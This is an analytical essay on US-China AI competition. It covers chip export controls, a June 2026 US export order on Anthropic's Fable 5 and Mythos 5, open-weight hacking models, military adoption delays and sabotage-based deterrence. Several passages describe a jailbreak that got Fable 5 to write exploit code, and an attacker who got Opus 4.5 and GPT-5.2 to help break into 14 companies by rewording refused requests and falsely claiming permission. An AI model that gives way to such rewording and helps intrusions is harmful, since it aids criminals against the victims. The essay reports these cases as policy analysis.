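Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the case for chip controls depends on when AI will have its main effects. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding criticises a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic calls for stricter enforcement of the controls and describes a short period when the United States can secure its lead. Ding replies that people have been predicting transformative AI within two years for as long as Ding has worked in the field, and that earlier general-purpose technologies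 took decades to spread through economies and armies.

If AI takes ten years or more to have its main effects, the drawbacks of the controls have time to build up. A shortage of American chips gives China more reason to develop its own and to build supply chains that future controls cannot reach. Ding also warns that tighter controls make cooperation on AI safety harder. The United States would have lengthened its lead by a few months early on, when that mattered little, and would have less influence later.

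A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. Suppose the controls add *B* months to the lead until China has its own supply of advanced chips, and take *C* months off it afterwards. If a month is worth the same in either period, the controls are worthwhile when the probability that decisive capabilities arrive in the first period is greater than

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the controls lengthen the lead by three months now and shorten it by one month later, they increase the expected lead when decisive AI arrives as long as the probability that it arrives during the first period is above 25%. If they shorten the lead by six months later, that probability has to exceed 67%. Nobody knows how large the gain or the loss is, but people may disagree about the controls only because they expect decisive AI at different times.

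McGuire argues that China has become more reliant on American technology after almost four years of controls. As evidence, McGuire points to Kimi K3, which is free to download but too large for an ordinary computer. Almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American companies. This suggests that replacing American chips takes a long time, which makes *C* less of a worry for the next few years. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, since Chinese companies had little reason to switch while they could still rent Nvidia's chips. Parekh describes Huawei as increasingly central to Chinese AI now that those chips are harder to get.

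Another reply is that decisive capabilities may already be arriving. A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that it too readily dismissed very fast improvement, including AI that helps build better AI. Ding had already partly answered this by citing an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote an entire software product, but three engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its mistakes. Reorganising a whole economy or army around such systems would take far longer.

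Hacking does not fit Ding's timetable, however, because Mythos Preview searched for flaws and criminals ran their 2026 campaigns without an economy having to reorganise first. Chip controls are therefore easier to justify where a lead of a few months would give defenders time to repair their systems than where a country hopes to gain lasting economic or military superiority.

Ding's warning also applies much more to chips than to chipmaking machines. American chips sold in China take customers from Huawei, but advanced machines sold there help Chinese factories replace American chips for good. A government that expects AI to take a decade could therefore allow more chip sales to China, but it would have good reason to keep restricting the machines.

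## Can a government put export controls on a model itself?

Chip controls work slowly because they mainly affect models that a rival has yet to train. In June 2026 the US government tried a faster approach by putting export controls on two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the controls after 18 days. A government can enforce such an order against a company in its own country that keeps its weights private, although lawyers dispute whether current American law allows it. It cannot use one to control weights that a foreign company has already published.

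### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it could no longer give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

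The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could get around the safeguards. Jacob Helberg, the architect of the administration's Pax Silica technology alliance, later said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep ...* (2026).

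Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, companies could hardly release any new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

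Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it is specific enough that Amazon or the government could contradict it. The government had given no technical explanation by 18 June. That day, four members of the House, two from each party, asked for one in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether open-weight models had the same capability.

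Some critics suspected that the government had motives besides security. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

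On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June, and the public could use the model again on 1 July.

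By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects risky requests, to block the Amazon technique. The classifier blocked it more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. Lutnick's second letter cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The order thus gave the government bargaining power that it did not have under its voluntary review system, announced ten days earlier.

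### Is using a model an export?

American exporters normally consult published rules to see whether they need a licence. The Commerce Department can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that particular transactions need a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific Chinese customers, often before it issues a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreigner in the world.

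The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking capabilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about those services. But it knows of no precedent for using that worry to require licences for everyone else, including civilians in countries such as Canada.

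The ban could apply to foreigners inside the United States under the "deemed export" doctrine. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, since the colleague can take the knowledge home. The doctrine makes sense for designs and source code, which people can copy or remember.

It fits an AI service less well. A customer in London who asks Fable 5 to repair a program receives text, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. Under the Commerce Department's earlier opinions on cloud computing, remote use is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the department's website at the time of the order. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over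 remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think the department lacks that power.

It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology" under these rules. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was needed in this way. Earlier rules covered a model's weights, but never the model as a service.

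The government's position is easier to defend as policy. A spy can get most of Mythos 5's value for hacking by sending it requests, without seeing the weights, so a control that covers only the weights misses the most common way of using the model. But if remote use is an export, any American company whose online tools find software flaws might need licences for its foreign customers. It would be better for Congress to make such a large change than for the government to make it in a private letter.

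The letter also did not specify how capable a model had to be before other developers needed a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds, so that every company would know which models raise concern. The House members asked whether the department had skipped the public notice and consultation between agencies that the 2018 act requires. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. The government's withdrawal of the order probably made the case moot, which would leave the department free to try again.

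### What could the order protect?

While the order was in force, the security analyst Tom Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such controls are pointless. Moonshot had released its open-weight Kimi 2.5 in January 2026, only one to two months after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out, and an independent evaluation found it competitive with them on structured hacking tasks. Newer versions were already appearing. Expert hackers could get good results from such models even though the models were weaker than those at the frontier.

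Uren also described how little skill an attacker now needs. A young man in Addis Ababa used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often giving them only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted that he had permission to test the systems. Uren thought the attacker could have done the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine. Governments should therefore prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and work on better security instead of export bans.

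Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, supports this point less than it first seemed to. Testers found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was then four months old, and Mythos 5 was much stronger. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Fable 5 scored 78%. Different testers produced these scores, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 54 points.

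Uren had conceded that Kimi 2.5 was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that made Mythos worrying. A model nearly as good at routine hacking may still be months behind at discovering flaws nobody knows about. The table shows the most time the order could have gained for each skill if the government had never lifted it.

| What an attacker wants | First open-weight model that offers it | Time the order could have gained |
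|---|---|---|
| The flaws and exploit code from the Amazon report | Kimi K2.7, June | None, because weaker Claude models stayed on sale |
| Routine hacking at the level of Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2, 16 June | None, because Opus 4.6 stayed on sale |
| Complete attacks on software, built without human help | GLM-5.3, 25 August | 74 days |
| Mythos 5's results on AISI's defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 145 days |

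Uren was right about ordinary crime but wrong about the strongest skills, at least for the rest of the summer. Seventy-four days would be just enough for the repairs in the earlier browser example. Even so, the order was a poor way to protect that time. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale to foreigners, who could use it for some of the same attacks if they got past its safeguards. Mythos 5 was already limited to vetted organisations, and Fable 5 had filters. If Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners, the order would also have left American criminals free to use Fable 5.

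The order would have added real protection if someone had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. No tester had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. If that happened, it would be reasonable to shut the model off for a few weeks while the company repaired its filters. The shutdown should apply to everyone, since attackers can lie about their nationality or use a stolen account.

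After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with widely available tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon jailbreak would score close to zero on the first criterion, since Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit code. Because that criterion depends on what other available models can do, the same jailbreak would be rated less serious as open-weight models improve. A government that used the scale would have to review its order after each strong open-weight release, and drop the order once attackers no longer needed the controlled model.

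### Published weights and allied defenders

The United States cannot usefully extend such an order to GLM-5.2. Z.ai does not need an American licence to publish the weights in China, and anyone who has downloaded them can share copies. Washington could tell American websites to remove the weights, or forbid Americans to run them. But criminals would get them from a foreign site, and the ban would mostly affect people who obey the law, such as the staff at Hugging Face who used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. Girnus compared this to the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and largely failed.

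Export controls on closed models hurt friendly countries. According to Axios, losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. For most of that month, the order barred citizens of every member except the United States from using Anthropic's best model for defence. As written, it also covered British staff at AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

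Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, thought it absurd that a government that favoured selling advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. If enough of them left, the order would help shorten the lead it was meant to protect.

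American organisations on the trusted list lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for access on 30 June, while the company negotiated with the government on their behalf. They could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, so their repair work could have continued. Attackers got a tool comparable to Fable 5 when GLM-5.3's weights were published, 77 days after Fable 5's release. Organisations that relied on Fable 5 lost it for 19 of those days, about a quarter of the period.

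The longer-term harm may be a loss of trust. A hospital in Canada has now seen that an American model can become unavailable in one afternoon because of a letter the hospital is not allowed to read. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the hospital runs on its own machines, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A licence that automatically covered vetted defenders in allied countries would have avoided much of this damage. The government moved partway towards such a licence on 26 June, when it exempted its partners' foreign employees.

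### Rules on model access since June

The United States has removed its only general export control on AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states. Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission also removed the category for model weights.

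The same November rule controls rented computing by requiring licenses for the chips. Shipping a chip is clearly an export, so this approach avoids the question of whether remote use is one too. But the rule gives the government no way to stop a foreigner from using a finished model.

Congress has considered broader powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Such a law would suit a case like Fable 5 better than export controls do, because a dangerous jailbreak is also dangerous when Americans use it. But efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US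 Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September, AI executives instead signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not access through websites, apps and developer interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Using DeepSeek's online service from Paris would need no licence, but installing a controlled model on a server there might. The American order treated both remote access and installation abroad as exports.

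The Chinese distinction is sensible because a company can cut off an online customer but cannot take back a file. It could matter more for security than anything Washington can do, because Beijing is the only government that can stop Chinese companies from publishing their strongest models. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on overseas access to those models. The ministry cited the danger of AI that writes malicious software by itself as one reason for its proposal.

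So far, Beijing seems to want oversight more than restriction. The draft offers simpler licences for open-source exports and exempts technology that is already public. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), companies had to register certain transfers from 16 October, before the final rules, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the ministry announced its plan.

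## What is a lead of months or years worth to a state?

A longer lead over China justifies export controls only if it makes the United States stronger or safer. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that a lead of one to two years would be an enormous advantage. Jeffrey Ding, the critic of chip controls, replies that technologies of this kind take decades to change armies and economies, and that countries gain more from using them widely than from inventing them first. In 2026 an American intelligence agency was using a new model within two weeks of its announcement, while most of the US military waited months for one, so the value of a lead depends heavily on the task.

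### Anthropic's two scenarios

In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks the United States and its allies could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in the chip controls and stopping distillation. It focuses on 2028 because it expects transformative AI by then, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center".

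In the first scenario, the United States does these things and its lead keeps growing. American companies release a model in 2028 that is as big an advance as Mythos Preview was, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and security teams use it to keep Chinese hackers out of their networks.

In the second scenario, the United States leaves the gaps open and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. Beijing gets its companies and agencies to adopt AI quickly, and its military hackers break into more of the world's infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres to poorer countries, which gives the Chinese government influence there.

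Anthropic describes several ways for a lead to become power:

- **First access.** If a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone else had such a model.
- **Faster research.** Better AI speeds up work on chips, biotechnology and materials. It also helps to build the next AI model, so a lead can feed itself.
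- **Bargaining strength.** A country that is far ahead attracts allies and has more to offer or withhold when it negotiates with Beijing.
- **Setting the rules.** The leader's laws and values shape how others use AI. Anthropic fears that a Chinese lead would spread automated surveillance and repression, which need far fewer human enforcers.

Anthropic's own second scenario weakens its argument. In it, China's models are slightly worse, but China gains power by adopting them faster. Anthropic accepts that this could happen, yet still ranks model intelligence above adoption, worldwide sales and political stability.

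It also claims that a government can field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". If so, even a lead of a few months would give the United States a period when only its forces had the newest capability. But Anthropic says that in the second scenario, democracies would get no security advantage from a lead that short.

### Invention or adoption?

Anthropic bases the claim about weeks on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding answers in ChinAI that people have exaggerated how useful AI has been in drones, and that many problems must still be solved before armies can use AI drones on a large scale.

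Ding's broader argument draws on history. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how armed forces adopted electricity, a general-purpose technology (one that keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere). Industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but electricity took until the 1920s to have its full effect on factory productivity. Owners first had to replace the single engine that drove the whole factory with a separate motor for each machine, and then rearrange the building.

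Armed forces were slow for similar reasons. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, armies might not feel its main effects until around the 2050s.

Submarines spread much faster than electricity. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. A submarine was one weapon with a small specialist crew, whereas electricity changed signalling, lighting, gunnery and transport, and needed trained people in all of them. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines but fell far behind in electrical communications. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans had detailed knowledge of Russian messages and marching orders,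 and captured 100,000 men.

A lead can still be valuable despite this history. Russia pioneered some uses of electricity, including mines in the Crimean War, but gained little from them because it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. By the same reasoning, a country with a strong AI industry may keep its military advantage for decades, since a slower country cannot catch up by copying one invention. Ding and Dafoe make this argument against scholars who expect commercial AI to spread quickly to every army and make armies more equal in strength.

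China may also be worse at adopting AI than Anthropic assumes. According to ChinAI, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the rate of American ones, even though China has strong cloud companies. Ding also finds that the Chinese military shares technology, facilities and staff with industry much less efficiently than the American military does. If AI follows the same pattern, China would lag in using it even with equally good models. But cloud computing is only one precedent, and Beijing is pushing AI much harder.

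Ding and Dafoe warn that their study covers a single technology. They also wrote before chatbots were widely used, and a military can install software much faster than it can wire a fleet. Hacking with AI seems closer to the submarine than to electricity, because a small group of specialists already does the work and can use a better tool immediately.

### How quickly do soldiers and spies get new models?

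The US military has tried to adopt AI faster than it adopted radio. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told its AI office to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Microsoft had taken 18 months to offer GPT-4 in its cloud for top-secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

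The new target proved hard to meet. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic then ended the plan to add Claude. ChatGPT was due in early July (Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

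Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok went live the same day and that the service is approved only for unclassified work. The wait from the December launch was almost nine months, longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. The Pentagon spent some of that time approving new suppliers, a step it does not have to repeat for every update.

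Once a model is available, people use it. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and it has about half a million heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). But the military version does much less than the commercial one. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let this official build AI agents or connect the model to an email inbox.

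Changing the model is quicker where a system already uses AI. In late February the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products. By 10 September about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models. That included all the work on Maven, Palantir's military data system, which had switched "months ago".

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and carries out cyberattacks, was the fastest. Axios reported that it was using Mythos Preview 12 days after the model was announced, despite the Pentagon's ban. The agency was scanning its own systems for flaws, according to *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* (Curry, 2026). Mythos also found flaws in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

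The evidence about attacks is less certain. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, describes about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA. Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, summarises a Financial Times report on the same engineers and says it was unclear whether they or the model were taking part in hacking operations.

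A simple formula combines these delays with the lead. Suppose the leader's developers are *L* months ahead, the leader's armed forces need *F* months to put a new model into use, and the rival's forces need *G* months. The leader's forces then work with the best model of *F* months ago, and the rival's forces with the equal of the leader's best model of *L* + *G* months ago. The leader's advantage in actual use is therefore

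*L* + *G* − *F*

The table uses the American delays above. The rival's delays are assumptions.

| Situation | Lead | Leader's delay | Rival's delay | Leader's advantage in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking agencies on both sides | 6 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months | 6 months |
| Office work, equally slow rival | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Office work, fast rival | 6 months | 9 months | 2 months | None, rival ahead by 1 month |
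| Top-secret work at GPT-4's pace | 6 months | 18 months | 9 months | None, rival ahead by 3 months |
| Office work, fast rival, Anthropic's minimum goal | 12 months | 9 months | 2 months | 5 months |

If a state has a six-month lead but takes nine months to put a new model into military use, its forces get the model three months after the rival's developers have matched it. The model can't help them in a crisis before then. If the rival also takes nine months, the leader's forces still get the model six months before the rival's forces do, but if the rival takes three months or less, the leader's forces get no head start.

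Cutting three months from the Pentagon's delay would therefore help its forces as much as adding three months to the lead, which is roughly what the chip controls may achieve. It would also be less likely to provoke China. But the January memorandum accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, and a model that behaves badly in a military system could do more damage than an old one.

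In hacking, even a short lead can bring lasting gains. Secrets that an agency steals are still useful six months later, when its rival has the same model, and the flaws it repairs in its own systems stay repaired. Access to a victim's systems is less durable, because the victim can get a similar model and use it to find how the agency got in.

A government can also waste its lead. In June, when Mythos 5 was about two weeks old, parts of the NSA lost access to it after the White House limited the model's use (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

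### When could a few months be decisive?

So far, a six-month lead has given the United States useful advantages but nothing close to control over China. Whether such a lead could give it that control later depends on how AI progress changes.

As with the hacking time horizons, a fixed lag keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant as long as capability doubles at a steady rate. A follower one doubling behind always has half the leader's capability.

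The result is different if growth keeps accelerating towards some date. Let *t* be the number of months left until that date, and suppose capability is proportional to 1/*t*. It doubles between twelve months and six months before the date, doubles again in the next three months, and again in the next six weeks. A follower six months behind is where the leader was when *t* + 6 months remained, so the ratio of their capabilities is

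(*t* + 6) / *t*

| Months left for the leader | Ratio with a 6-month lag | Ratio with a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 25 |

The lag stays the same, but a modest advantage becomes a very large one in less than a year. The formula gives infinite capability on the date itself, so real growth would have to leave this path earlier, and how far it would get before then is the important question.

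This kind of growth requires AI to do almost all the work of improving AI, so that a model twice as capable makes progress twice as fast. If discoveries get harder to find as fast as the models improve, the two effects cancel and growth is only exponential. The leader also has to keep its newest models to itself, since a follower that could buy, distil or steal them would not stay six months behind.

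Then the leader has to use its advantage quickly. Suppose its progress stops one month before the date, when it is seven times as capable as the follower. If the follower continues along the same path, the ratio falls to 4 after three months and to 2 after five, and the two are equal after six. An army that takes nine months to adopt a model would finish after the lead had gone. The leader's best chance of a decisive advantage would be something it could do entirely through computers, such as disabling the rival's networks.

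The main argument against such an explosion is that some parts of research are hard to speed up. A training run may last three months however clever its designers are, and new data centres need chips, power and builders. If AI makes nine tenths of the work instant but the last tenth takes as long as before, research becomes ten times as fast and cannot get any faster.

This makes an endless acceleration unlikely. The frontier's recent speed-up was a single increase, whereas the 1/*t* path would need repeated increases at ever shorter intervals. But a short lead could still do harm, because at ten times the old speed, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old speed.

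Turning intelligence into physical power takes time too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a better model does not create drones, because someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would remain in control of an AI powerful enough to make all of that unimportant. The case for a decisive lead depends on AI that is strong enough to overwhelm a nuclear power and still reliably follows its owner's orders.

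### How might a rival respond?

All these calculations assume that the follower just keeps working, but a government that expected to lose everything in a few months would have strong reasons to do something else.

The least violent option is theft. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote an older remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a state which made stealing the company's weights its top priority "would succeed". Companies have had time to improve their security since then, but a decisive lead would also make the leader's weights much more valuable to thieves.

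A rival could also attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. If the American lead grew very large, Beijing might think this was its last chance to act. A lead that Anthropic expects to deter aggression might therefore cause it, especially if the United States announced that it was aiming for dominance.

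Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their theory, if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. No state makes the attempt, because each knows that the others can do this.

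Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already largely exists, because data centres are easy targets and their defenders cannot stop every attack. They want governments to make it more stable by saying clearly what would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance. If they are right, a lead is useful to a state only until it frightens others into attacking.

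Critics doubt that the threat would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear attack is obvious but the moment when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance is not. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in 2025. Spies can count data centres, but they may miss a better training method or a model that a company uses only internally. A state could then attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. On the accelerating path, the leader's advantage grows from 2 to 7 in five months, which leaves little time to detect the change, agree on a response and carry it out.

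Another objection is that sabotage only works before the rival succeeds, which rewards the side that acts early. Under nuclear deterrence, each side can wait because the threat is to retaliate after an attack. Sabotage also might not achieve much, because a developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and resume training. And a country whose data centres had just been bombed might strike back.

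Defenders of the theory can answer that sabotage only needs to delay the leader. An attack that sets the leader back six months erases a six-month lead but only shortens a 24-month lead to 18. A longer lead is therefore harder to erase, though it also gives the rival more reason to attack and to use more force. Sabotage seems believable as a last resort, but too unpredictable for any government to rely on it to keep the peace.

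### What did the nuclear monopoly buy?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That lead of just over four years was much longer than any AI developer has had, and it was in a much more destructive technology.

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki about three weeks after the first test, and Japan surrendered within days. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan that same week. After that, the United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs under a plan for international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused and kept building its own. Soviet-backed communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. From June 1948 the Soviet Union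 blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and the Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. According to declassified figures, it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, about 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. For the first half of its lead, it could not have used them on the scale a war with the Soviet Union would have needed. Even in May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and would not, by themselves, force a surrender.

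American leaders were also unwilling to start such a war, and Stalin seems to have known it. During the Berlin blockade the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The monopoly may still have reassured Western Europe while American troops went home. It may also have discouraged a Soviet invasion, although there is little evidence that Stalin planned one.

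The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than the government expected. A month before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Spies had given Soviet scientists the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which probably saved them a year or two. A government that relies on a 24-month lead in AI could be just as wrong about when it will end.

The American nuclear monopoly is evidence against Anthropic's hope that a lead would bring bargaining strength. Four years of monopoly did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept American rules, and fear of the bomb gave it more reason to refuse them. A rival may be more willing to negotiate when it has something similar to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first major treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, when both had large arsenals.

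AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make a lead more valuable. A company can copy a finished model in minutes, whereas the United States needed years to build its arsenal. Governments use hacking every day without starting a war, so they would be less afraid to use an advantage in hacking than a nuclear one. Unlike a bomb, an AI model could also help design a better one. If AI research accelerates sharply, a one-year lead could matter more than the four-year nuclear monopoly did.

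The American advantage in nuclear weapons outlasted the American monopoly. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. Computing power could similarly preserve an American advantage in AI after a rival catches up. If China matched the best American model tomorrow, American companies would still have about nine times as much compute and could run far more copies of their models.

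## Can the leader afford to slow down?

A developer with a lead can try to pull further ahead or use some of the lead for safety work. If a company is six months ahead of its closest rival, it can take an extra three months to test a model, secure the weights and study what went wrong in training, and still be ahead. People in the industry call this deliberate slowdown "pacing". A company with a shorter lead has less time for this work.

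### Why close rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

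A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team builds a safe AI, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

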